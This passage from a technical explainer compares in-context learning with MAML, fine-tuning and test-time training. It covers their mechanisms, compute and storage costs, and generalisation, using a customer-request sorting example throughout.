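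Unlike MAML's θ, the starting point w = 0 contains no knowledge of earlier tasks. In this account, that knowledge is in the attention matrices, which set the step size and the measure of similarity. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* analyses a simplified layer that predicts (1/N Σ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀWx, where the matrix W is learned in meta-training. If every task depends on the same k directions out of d, meta-training can make W give the others little weight. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with k, up to logarithmic factors, while for any learner that starts from scratch it grows with d. If a request had a thousand measurable features and only ten ever mattered, the meta-trained layer would need far fewer demonstrations.

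Practical transformers use softmax, and the calculation changes in an informative way. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, show that for classification with inputs of length 1, a softmax layer can carry out one gradient step with xᵢ·x replaced by

exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²)

When σ is small, a demonstration's weight drops quickly with its distance from the new input, so the nearest demonstrations count most. The step size also depends on how many demonstrations are close to the new input. On a difficult synthetic classification task, trained one-layer models with softmax attention did better than ones with linear attention.

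The evidence from language models is much weaker. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the supporting experiments train transformers directly on in-context tasks, which ordinary pretraining doesn't do. They also object that the hand-built weights have properties that real language models lack. In their tests on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, putting demonstrations in the prompt changed the output probabilities in different ways than gradient descent did. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The derivation proves that attention can carry out gradient descent, and the experiments show that small transformers learn to do so, but it is still a hypothesis that language models do the same.

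### Inferring the task by Bayes' rule

Suppose there are two ways to read the firm's categories. On the usual reading, every complaint about a faulty product goes into "Refund/Exchange". On a rarer reading, it goes there only if the customer asks for money or a replacement, and otherwise into the mixed category. Before any demonstrations, the odds of the rarer reading are 1 to 9. Each demonstration is a complaint that the clerk put in the mixed category. It is five times as likely under the rarer reading, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 5.

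| Demonstrations | Odds of the rare reading | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | 74% |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | 93% |

Each demonstration adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. A reading with prior odds of 1 to 999 would need five such demonstrations to become the more likely one. A demonstration that fits both readings equally well multiplies the odds by 1, so adding more of these doesn't change the odds.

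*In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) tested this account on transformers trained on mixtures of tasks. In one mixture, each task was a linear function of ten inputs, with coefficients from one of two clusters. The exact Bayesian predictor averages the best prediction for each cluster, weighted by the cluster's probability given the examples. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched this predictor's, whichever cluster the prompt came from. The weighted average identifies and solves the task at once, so the network doesn't have to identify the task first. In another experiment, with functions built from waves of different frequencies, the model favored low frequencies only if they had been more common in pretraining.

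*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from language models. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 demonstrations of yes-or-no answers that fitted a certain personality. The probability that the model answered in the same way followed an S-shaped curve as the number of demonstrations increased. They fitted a formula that adds the log prior odds to the accumulated evidence and treats steering (adding a vector to the network's internal activations) as a change in the prior. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities.

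The result differs from the simple calculation in one respect. The evidence from N demonstrations grew in proportion to N¹⁻ᵃ, where a > 0, so later demonstrations added less than earlier ones. With a = 0.5, three demonstrations would bring the rare reading to 64% instead of 93%. The formula has free parameters, which make a good fit easier, and it describes behaviour without showing how the network produces it.

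Aswadi and colleagues identify a related weakness in this kind of evidence. Two different sets of beliefs about the task can have the same average and therefore lead to the same prediction, so a transformer can match a Bayesian formula's predictions without matching the beliefs behind them. The researchers recover the whole distribution by continuing the prompt many times, but so far they have done this only with small synthetic models.

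### Error that pretraining can remove and error that only context can

The Bayesian view also gives an exact answer to the question of how much a better model would help. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the expected squared error of any in-context learner into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal Bayesian one. More pretraining or a better network can reduce it. The posterior variance is the error that remains even in the ideal prediction, because the demonstrations don't fully determine the task. Only more context can reduce it.

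When the two readings in the example disagree on a new request, the answer can be coded as 1 under the rare reading and 0 under the usual one. After two demonstrations, the ideal prediction is 0.735, with an expected squared error of 0.735 × 0.265 = 0.195. A poorer model that predicts 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. The difference of 0.055, called the Bayes gap, equals (0.735 − 0.5)². Further pretraining on the same mixture of tasks could remove this gap but not the 0.195, which is the posterior variance. A third demonstration would lower that variance to about 0.06.

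Wakayama and Suzuki also prove that uncertainty about the type of task falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, provided that each demonstration favours the true type on average. The model must still learn the particular task within that type, which is the remaining difficulty. For the request sorter, a few demonstrations might establish that the task is to sort requests by what the customer wants, but learning how the firm treats borderline cases would take many more.

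These two results don't depend on the network's design. A third result, on how fast the Bayes gap shrinks with pretraining, holds only for a simplified transformer that gives every demonstration equal attention. Standard attention was tested in a GPT-2-type network trained on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. The gap generally shrank with more training prompts or more examples in each. About three examples were often enough to identify the type of task, though noisier data slowed this down. The theory assumes a fixed, finite list of task types, so the figure of three is not a rule for language models.

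### Heads that match and copy

Other research looks for the parts of the network that carry out this adaptation. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records the previous token at each position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that such heads are the main source of in-context learning. In small attention-only networks, they formed during training at the same time as the networks got better at using a long context.

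However, exact copying is too simple to sort requests. The last token of the prompt, "Category", has occurred nine times before, each time followed by a label. A head that only matched this token would predict the same mix of labels for every new request. Copying also can't produce an answer that is not in the prompt. If the demonstrations pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, the model has to answer "Cairo" for Egypt with no earlier "Cairo" to copy.

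Function-vector heads are a better candidate. They produce a compact encoding of the task, which researchers can extract and insert into another prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified these heads by shuffling the labels of the demonstrations in a prompt, then replacing one head's output with its average over correctly labeled prompts for the same task. A head scored higher the more this replacement raised the probability of the right answer.

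One study compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads but sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

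Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work mainly to the choice of measure. Earlier researchers compared the prediction error at the 500th token of a text with that at the 50th. Induction heads matter more than function-vector heads for this measure in most of the models, but it is a poor guide to accuracy with demonstrations. Many function-vector heads also started out as induction heads during training and changed later, while no induction heads started out as function-vector heads.

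Minegishi and colleagues followed a two-layer network as it learned to infer a task from four examples. The same item had a different label in each of three tasks. The item the network had to label was never among the examples, so it could not copy the answer from a matching example. Accuracy rose in three stages. At first the network relied on memorized tasks, ignored the examples, and got 30–40% right. It then began to use the labels in the prompt, but not the items paired with them, and reached about 75%. Finally it matched each item in the examples with its label and reached 100%. The middle stage may help explain why some language models still do well when the labels in their prompts are random.

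The three accounts can all be partly true. For linear regression with a Gaussian prior on w and Gaussian noise, a formula called ridge regression gives the Bayesian prediction, and gradient descent can approximate it. A language model could store its estimate of the task as a function vector. But no experiment has yet shown one complete mechanism in a large model. The largest language model in the studies above has 9 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3.

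### How varied the training tasks must be

A Bayesian predictor gives zero probability to any task outside its prior. If a network had learned exactly the distribution of a few training tasks, it could only choose among those tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can learn new ones.

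Each of their tasks was a linear function with eight coefficients, and each prompt held up to 16 noisy examples. They drew a fixed set of M coefficient vectors and trained on prompts from these alone. There are two ideal strategies to compare the transformer with. The memorizing predictor averages the M known vectors, giving each one a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is its summed squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. This is the best possible strategy for the training tasks. The generalizing predictor allows for every possible vector and uses ridge regression:

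w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs and y contains their outputs.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of training on more data from the same tasks changed at a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). The extra data pushed the transformer towards memorizing below this threshold and improved its performance on new tasks above it. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold, and larger networks had a higher one.

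Unlike task memorization, the memorizing predictor still uses the support set to choose among known tasks. Suppose a developer trained the request sorter on prompts from only ten firms. Given an eleventh firm's demonstrations, it might apply whichever of the ten firms' habits fit them best. This could look like successful adaptation unless the new firm's habits differed from all ten.

Above the threshold, the transformer did worse on its training tasks than the memorizing predictor would have. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, but the solution becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. Networks tend towards simple solutions, so they generalize until enough training has made the lower loss outweigh the extra complexity. A formula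 based on this idea, with three free parameters, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly in three synthetic settings.

The same trade-off can make in-context learning fade. At intermediate task diversity, Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers generalized first and switched to memorizing later in training. The time before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a related case in which a network ends up combining knowledge in its weights with information from the context. In 2026, Aswadi and colleagues again found both the threshold and the fading when they directly examined the models' estimates of the task.

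All these results come from small transformers and tasks that researchers can count. Nobody knows how many tasks a language model's pretraining text contains, so nobody can tell which side of a threshold the model is on. The findings apply more directly to people who train a model on a narrow collection of prompts, because more data doesn't make up for a lack of different tasks.

### Choosing and arranging the demonstrations

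The user's main choice is which examples to include. In Bayesian terms, a useful demonstration is one that would be unlikely if the model had the task wrong. A complaint that this firm files in an unexpected place is therefore much more informative than an obvious refund request. Adding a request nearly identical to one already included helps little. If the refund examples all mention a Saturday, the set should also include a refund request that doesn't and a Saturday request of another kind. The softmax result suggests including examples similar to the requests the model will receive, because these may influence the answer most.

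The right number of demonstrations depends on how unusual the task is. A few may be enough for familiar categories, but habits that contradict the usual reading need more because they start with a low prior. Stating the rule in plain words may raise this prior and reduce the number needed by several. Each added demonstration also contributes less evidence than the last, according to the slowing growth that Bigelow and colleagues measured. With a = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. A sensible test is to measure accuracy on separate requests with 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9 demonstrations. The test with none is useful because Xie and colleagues found cases in their synthetic data where a model did better without demonstrations.

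The order of independent examples can affect a language model, though it makes no difference to a gradient step or to Bayes' rule. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so each demonstration can draw only on those before it. Xie and colleagues' small models were also sensitive to order. It therefore helps to try several random orders on the same test requests, because if accuracy varies a lot between them, a good score from a single order is partly luck.

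The attention patterns in GPT2-XL suggest that the prompt's format should make it easy for the network to connect each label to its request and to find the labels again. Every demonstration should have the same layout and use the exact category names that the firm wants back. The prompt should end where the next label belongs.

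## Computing costs, and methods that combine the two

Each demonstration in a prompt is more text for the model to read at every query. A model adapted by gradient descent reads the support set only while it trains. To compare their costs, it helps to separate three bills:

| | Before the task is known | Adapting to one task | Each later query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Meta-training with two loops | A few gradient steps | Reading the query |
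| Ordinary fine-tuning | Pretraining | Usually many gradient steps | Reading the query |
| In-context learning | Pretraining | Nothing | Reading the demonstrations and the query |

A firm that uses an existing language model pays only a tiny share of the initial training cost, because the developer spreads that cost over all its customers. MAML's meta-training usually serves one family of tasks, so fewer users share its cost.

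### Why meta-training needs so much memory

To find the meta-gradient, the software works backwards through the inner loop, from the query loss to the starting weights. At each inner step it needs the weights from that step and the activations, the intermediate results from running the network on the support set. It has to keep all of these until the backward calculation reaches them, whereas ordinary training can discard them after every step. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, put the memory for T inner steps at roughly

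T × (A + W + V)

where A is the memory for one step's activations, W for the weights, and V for the optimiser's running averages. When Rajeswaran and colleagues ran MAML with a four-layer network on 20-way 5-shot Omniglot, about 16 inner steps filled a 12 GB graphics processor. Implicit MAML's memory use stayed flat.

A common remedy is checkpointing, which stores only the weights and the optimiser's averages from each step and recomputes the activations when the backward calculation needs them. This reduces memory to about A + T × (W + V). Activations usually take far more space than weights, so the saving is large, but the memory for weights and averages still grows with T. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, W is 16 GB. An optimiser with two running averages per weight adds 32 GB, so five inner steps need 240 GB before counting activations.

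First-order MAML does not store the path or compute the Hessian term. In 2017, Finn and colleagues found that leaving out the extra backward pass sped up network computation by roughly 33%. The saving depends on the number of inner steps, because full MAML needs a product with the Hessian at each one, so its computing time grows faster as steps are added.

Kemaev and colleagues reduce the memory and time needed to compute the exact meta-gradient. Standard software computes Hessian-vector products by running a backward pass through another backward pass, which requires storing the inner pass's activations. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a forward pass through the backward pass gives the same product without storing those activations. They tested this on MAML and two related problems, using language models with 57 to 306 million weights. Activation memory, which excludes the stored weights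 and optimiser averages, fell by about 75% in most configurations and by over 90% in the best ones. Each outer step took 12% less time at the median and up to 25% less.

*MAML-en-LLM* (Sinha, Yue and colleagues, 2024), an earlier attempt without these savings, applied full MAML to GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights. It compared MAML with MetaICL, which fine-tunes a model on prompts containing demonstrations from many tasks, with no inner loop. Training for 50,000 steps took about 12 hours with MAML and 5 with MetaICL. MAML's memory use also grew with the number of tasks per outer step, because each task needed its own adapted copy of the weights.

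The gain in accuracy was uncertain. Sinha and colleagues report that MAML beat MetaICL in five of seven groups of unseen tasks when both used the full training data and standard prompts. But they count the better of two MAML versions in each group, and each version alone beat MetaICL in only three. They also describe the training as unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate.

### A break-even case

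A language model with P weights performs about 2P operations on each token it reads, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training on a token takes about 6P operations, because the backward pass requires roughly twice as many as the forward pass. Both figures exclude the operations for comparing tokens in the attention layers, which add little for short prompts.

Suppose the firm has 40 sorted requests of 100 tokens each, or 4,000 tokens in all. Fine-tuning for ten passes over them takes 6P × 40,000 = 240,000P operations. Reading them once in a prompt takes 2P × 4,000 = 8,000P. Fine-tuning therefore takes as much computation as reading the demonstrations in 30 prompts, whatever the size of the model. With P = 8 billion weights, fine-tuning takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations, and reading the demonstrations takes 6.4 × 10¹³ per prompt. After the thirtieth query, fine-tuning requires less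 computation in total, and a busy help desk could reach that point within an hour.

MAML could reduce the compute needed for adaptation. A single inner step over the same 4,000 tokens takes as much compute as processing three prompts. If one step adapted the model as well as ten passes, it would save 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per firm. MAML would reduce total compute only once the savings across firms exceeded the compute used for meta-training.

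Finn and colleagues used 60,000 outer steps for images. With that many steps and four firms in each, even first-order MAML would use about 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, because every firm needs at least one gradient on its support set and one on a query set, here of the same size. The savings would make up for these operations only after about 53,000 new firms. A language model might need far fewer outer steps, but the saving per task is so small that the case for using MAML on a large model probably has to rest on better accuracy.

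### How prompt caching changes the answer

The break-even point of 30 assumes that the model reprocesses all the demonstrations for every query, which is often unnecessary. Tokens attend only to earlier ones, so if the demonstrations come first and never change, their keys and values in each attention layer are the same for every query. The server can store them in a key-value cache and process only the new query.

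The new tokens still have to attend to the stored ones. If the model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, each new token needs about 4 × 4,096 operations per stored token in each layer, half for the keys and half for the values. That comes to 2.1 × 10⁹ operations over all layers and all 4,000 stored tokens. A new request of 100 tokens therefore needs 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations, about a three-hundredth of the number needed to read the demonstrations again. The break-even point then moves from 30 queries to about 8,900.

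The firm's bill depends on its provider's prices. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens and priced training in proportion to operations, the two methods would cost the same after about 290 queries. Providers also delete caches that go unused for a while, so a firm that gets one request a day might pay the full price each time.

To benefit from caching, a prompt should begin with the fixed instructions and demonstrations and end with the new request. Even a small change near the start, such as a different date, makes the cache useless for everything after it. An agent that retrieves different demonstrations to match each request may therefore answer more accurately, but it has to process most of its prompt from scratch every time.

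### What it costs to store weights for each user

Fine-tuning for many users also takes up storage. At two bytes per weight, a full copy of the model with 8 billion weights needs 16 GB, so separate copies for a thousand firms would need 16 TB. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less storage. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a correction to each one, made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a correction of rank 16, the thin matrices together contain less than 1% as many numbers as the original.

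For the example above, the sizes are roughly these:

| Stored for each firm | Size |
|---|---|
| The 4,000 tokens as text | 16 kB |
| An adapter with 0.5% as many weights as the model | 80 MB |
| A key-value cache for the 4,000 tokens | 2.1 GB |
| A full copy of the weights | 16 GB |

Many models share keys and values between attention heads, which can make the cache several times smaller. The cache may still be larger than the adapter, but the server can delete it and rebuild it by processing the text once, whereas recreating a lost adapter requires training again.

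Separate weights also make it harder to serve many users at once. A server normally loads one set of weights and applies it to a batch of queries from different users. If each firm has its own full copy, the server has to load another 16 GB whenever it switches firms. Adapters reduce this problem because the firms still share the large matrices, and prompting avoids it because they share every weight.

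### Training on the prompt itself

Test-time training combines the two methods by training the model on the text in its prompt. The system uses the new weights only for that text and then discards them. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, from December 2025, describes a version named TTT-E2E, which learns its starting weights through gradients of gradients, as MAML does.

Its purpose is to make long prompts cheaper. With full attention, the cost of each new token grows with the length of the text before it. TTT-E2E lets each token attend only to the last 8,000 or so, called a sliding window, and relies on changes to the weights for anything older. It processes a long text as follows:

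1. Read the first 1,000 tokens with the starting weights W₀, predicting each token from the ones before it.
2. Average the prediction losses and take one gradient step, which gives W₁.
3. Read the next 1,000 tokens with W₁, take another step, and continue in this way to the end of the text.
4. Write the answer with the final weights, taking a further step after every 1,000 tokens written.

A transformer consists of blocks, each with an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position separately. TTT-E2E's steps update only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. They leave the attention layers fixed because updating them made the outer loop unstable. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

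The outer loop treats every training text as if it were a new prompt. It runs the steps above and averages the losses:

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t, i is the number of the 1,000-token chunk that contains it, and T is now the length of the text. The loss on each chunk is computed before the weights are updated on it, so every chunk serves first as a query set and then as a support set. The outer loop differentiates L through all the updates to adjust W₀. Unlike MAML, this method doesn't need a collection of separate datasets, since any long text can serve as a task.

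A toy experiment shows how much the outer loop matters. Researchers removed the attention layers from a small transformer, so it had no memory of earlier tokens. Test-time training from ordinary starting weights barely improved its predictions. When test-time training began from weights learned in the outer loop, the model predicted almost as well as a transformer with full attention.

The main model had 3 billion weights and trained on 164 billion tokens, first on web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens and then on books in sequences of up to 128,000. At every length up to 128,000 tokens, its average loss on unseen books was slightly lower than that of a full-attention model of the same size. At 128,000 tokens, it also processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast.

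The lower loss may not come from learning from the prompt. Most of the advantage came from the early tokens, and some of it appeared before the first gradient step, when the two models do the same calculation with different weights. The researchers suggest that W₀ only has to suit the next 1,000 tokens, while a fixed set of weights must suit the whole text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) found that TTT-E2E's advantage on the first 8,000 tokens, which all fit in the attention window, did not come from accumulated context. The updates do help with longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, the same network with a sliding window but no updates had the highest loss of all the models.

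TTT-E2E is poor at recalling exact details. In one test, the models had to find a pass-key hidden in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%, about the same as a sliding window without updates. The weights might retain the gist of an old customer file, but probably not an order number. None of the tests gave the model labelled examples of a new task, so they don't show whether it would sort requests better than ordinary prompting would.

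Training can also be slow, partly because the fast attention software used for ordinary training did not support gradients of gradients. With sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers usually do most of their pretraining, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long as full attention. At 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times as fast. The updated weights also take up memory for every prompt, because a server can't share them between prompts in a batch. In a version with 760 million weights, 88 million change with the text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* puts the extra memory per prompt at about 52% at 8,000 tokens.

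Two papers from 2026 address some of these problems with other forms of test-time training. *In-Place Test-Time Training* avoids training from scratch by adding test-time updates to an existing language model. The researchers trained the modified model and an unmodified copy on about 35 billion more tokens each. The modified model did better on long-context tests, with large gains at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

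*Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trains models of up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch. Its method keeps a separate learning rate and momentum for each token but calculates the updates for a whole chunk at once. It can train models as fast as efficient earlier methods do, and the models find details in the prompt more reliably. On a pass-key test, accuracy stayed above 90% with texts eight times as long as those in training. Storing context in weights therefore doesn't have to mean poor recall, at least for simple pass-keys.

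The inner loop can also train an adapter. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, it trains a LoRA adapter on a set of reasoning attempts at a problem, and the adapted model then writes the final solution. The outer loop scores that solution against a reference answer or with a reward.

### Fine-tuning on prompts with demonstrations

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) combines the two more simply. It fine-tunes a language model on one task, using prompts that contain demonstrations of that task, and also gives the model demonstrations with each later query. This is ordinary fine-tuning without MAML, so it needs no gradients of gradients. Unlike MetaICL, it trains on the user's task instead of a collection of other tasks.

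For the request sorter, the procedure would be:

1. Take the next sorted request and put up to K earlier ones, chosen at random, in front of it.
2. Predict its category and record whether the prediction is right.
3. Take several gradient steps on the request and its category, choosing new demonstrations from the earlier requests each time.
4. Go on to the next request.

The predictions in step 2 are a running test, since the model has not yet trained on the request. The user can run the procedure with several learning rates and numbers of gradient steps and keep the settings with the best running score. No examples have to be set aside for choosing the settings, which matters when there are only 30. The running score usually understates how well the final model will do, because it includes the early predictions. A fair estimate of the final model's accuracy still needs separate test requests.

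Bornschein and colleagues tested three sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, on 23 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a set of problems that language models found difficult in 2022. They compared the combination with prompting alone and fine-tuning alone:

| Labelled examples | Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2% | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3% | 52.8% | 62.6% |
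| 30 | Both | 55.3% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6% | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5% | 78.7% | 81.8% |

Prompting gained almost nothing from the additional examples, even though its reported score was the best across several numbers of demonstrations. Fine-tuning improved a lot and overtook prompting. The combination was the most accurate in every column, though with only a handful of examples it typically did about as well as prompting. On 11 other language tasks with at most 100 examples each, the combination reached 84.3% to 86.4%, depending on model size, while neither method alone exceeded 82.6%.

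It helped less with translation. From English into Kurdish or Bemba, the gain over prompting was small, and more examples hardly increased it. Into English, both kinds of fine-tuning made the translations slightly worse. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that the models rely on translation skills from pretraining, which a small amount of new data can't improve much and may damage.

The combination takes more compute to train because each example comes with several others. With five demonstrations per request, the firm's ten passes would cover 240,000 tokens instead of 40,000. Each later query would contain 500 tokens of demonstrations instead of 4,000. Without caching, the combination would use less total compute than a prompt with all 40 requests after about 206 queries. Five demonstrations is a reasonable number because, in a test on eight of the tasks, most of the improvement came from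 the first demonstration and accuracy levelled off at around five.

A larger saving comes from using a smaller model. With 30 examples, the 9-billion-weight model using the combined method was more accurate than the 27-billion-weight model using prompting alone. With about 150 examples, even the smallest model using the combined method did better than the largest using prompting. The smallest model needs less than a tenth as many operations per token as the largest. Caching does not remove this saving, because it applies to the text the model writes as well as the text it reads.

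Searching for good settings can take more computation than the final training run. Bornschein and colleagues tried three learning rates with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15 passes each, for a total of 99 passes over the data. With 30 examples, the combined method did about as well with one fixed setting as with a separate search for each task, though the researchers chose that setting using test results. With about 150 examples, the combined method lost one to three percentage points when it used a fixed setting instead of a search, while fine-tuning alone lost four to ten.

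LoRA worked nearly as well as changing all the weights. For the model with 9 billion weights, using LoRA instead changed the combination's accuracy from 68.8% to 67.6% with 30 examples and from 78.7% to 78.9% with about 150. A provider could therefore keep a small adapter and a few demonstrations for each firm instead of a full copy of the model.

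## How far each method generalises to unfamiliar tasks

Researchers describe both MAML and in-context learning as general, but they use the word in three senses. A general method may work with many kinds of model and loss function, it may be able to represent many ways of learning from examples, or it may stay accurate under distribution shift, when the tasks or data it meets in use differ from those in training. A method can be general in one sense without being general in another.

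### Models and loss functions

MAML is "model-agnostic" because its inner loop needs only a gradient, so Finn and colleagues could use it for regression, image classification and reinforcement learning. In-context learning needs a network that can process the support set and the query together, such as a transformer. However, it doesn't need access to the weights, so a firm can use it with a model hosted on someone else's servers.

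The loss function limits what one gradient step can learn. Finn and Levine proved that, with squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), one gradient step can approximate any learner that ignores the order of its examples. They found that the proof fails for absolute error. Suppose the model predicts 0. With the squared error ½(prediction − label)², the gradient with respect to the prediction is −5 if the label is 5 and −2 if the label is 2. With absolute error it is −1 in both cases, so the step is the same for both labels. An in-context learner takes the label itself as input, so it doesn't have this problem.

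*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader trade-off. A gradient shows directly how to lower the loss, but it may contain less information about the task than the examples do. Reading the examples directly keeps that information but takes more computation as their number grows.

### What each method can represent

Finn and Levine's theorem requires a deep network because a gradient step on one example makes only a rank-one change (a column vector times a row vector) to each weight matrix. Changes in several successive layers can combine into a more complex one.

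In one experiment, networks learned cubic polynomials from 40 points each. All the networks had about 40,000 weights, arranged in one to five hidden layers. With MAML, the deeper networks did better. Networks that received the polynomial's coefficients as an input gained nothing from a second hidden layer. One layer was therefore enough to represent the polynomials, but MAML needed the extra depth to learn them from examples.

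Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, proved a result in the other direction. They considered gradient-based learners such as MAML and two other families of meta-learner. For a new input x and n labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the other two make these predictions:

Metric-based: (1/n) Σ d(xᵢ, x) yᵢ

Amortized: f(x, (1/n) Σ [xᵢ, yᵢ])

A metric-based learner uses a learned function to compare the query with each example in the support set, or with the average example of each class. An amortized learner averages the support set into a single vector and passes it to a network along with the query. For any learner in the three families, with any weights, a transformer with a finite number of layers exists that makes the same predictions. The proof covers classification with a finite number of classes.

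In principle, a transformer could sort requests exactly as a MAML-trained network would, and a deep MAML-trained network could approximate any in-context learner that ignores the order of its demonstrations. Both theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist. Any difference in accuracy between the methods must come from the weights that training produces.

### What a transformer learns from mixed tasks

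To see what transformers learn in training, Wu and colleagues trained them on three types of synthetic classification task, each designed so that a known learner was best for it. The learners were MatchNet, which compares a query with every example, ProtoNet, which compares it with the average of each class, and an amortized learner called a conditional neural process. They left out gradient-based learners because it is hard to construct tasks for which these are provably the best.

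A transformer trained on a single type of task came very close to the best learner's accuracy and drew the same boundaries between classes. A transformer trained on all three types nearly matched each specialist on that specialist's own type. None of the three known learners could do this when trained on the same mixture.

The transformer might have learned to identify the type of task and then run the matching algorithm, which some researchers call algorithm selection. Wu and colleagues tested this with a new type of task, in which a point's class depended on whether it lay within a certain distance of the origin. All three known learners perform at chance on such tasks, so a model that selected among them would not improve with more examples. The transformer did improve, although it still made some errors.

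Wu and colleagues then returned to the three familiar types but drew the inputs from a different distribution. An ideal algorithm selector would have done as well as before, but the transformer's accuracy fell as the shift grew. They conclude that the transformer had learned its own algorithm, which depended on the training distribution. Similarly, a request sorter might cope with a firm that sorts by a new principle but do worse at an ordinary firm whose customers write in an unusual style.

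In Wakayama and Suzuki's theory, a shift in the inputs adds a penalty to the Bayes gap, the part of the error that better pretraining can remove. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the pretraining and new input distributions. The posterior variance depends only on the new domain. More demonstrations therefore make the task clearer but don't remove the penalty, which comes from that mismatch.

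Some shifts do little harm. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer trained on regression tasks of varied smoothness can both adapt to the difficulty of a new task and be robust to a shift in the task distribution. In its experiments, errors were similar with and without the shift. This result may differ from Wu and colleagues' because the training tasks were varied, though the two groups also studied different tasks and shifts. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) cites several other studies in which in-context learning outside the training distribution depended strongly on how much of the task space training covered.

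### How much of the task space training must cover

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how far in-context learning generalises to unfamiliar tasks. They varied the number of training tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had, and also how different the tasks were from each other. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs with a weight vector of length 1, so it can be represented as a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested them over the whole sphere, with up to 50 examples in each prompt.

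When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformers did well inside it and worse outside. With wider caps, they were about equally accurate everywhere. Noise in the labels raised this threshold to about 135°.

The training tasks for these transformers came from most of the task space, since a 120° cap covers about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions. Still, the most distant test tasks were at least 55° from any training task. A Bayesian predictor with a prior restricted to the cap could never have solved them, because its weight estimates would always fall within the range of its training tasks. Even transformers trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, generalised somewhat beyond it.

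Training on a wide range of tasks makes a transformer less accurate on familiar tasks when the prompt contains few examples. With short prompts, transformers trained on narrow caps predicted familiar tasks better than ordinary least squares did, because their training had narrowed the range of likely tasks, while transformers trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. A developer whose customers all have similar tasks might therefore prefer a more specialised model.

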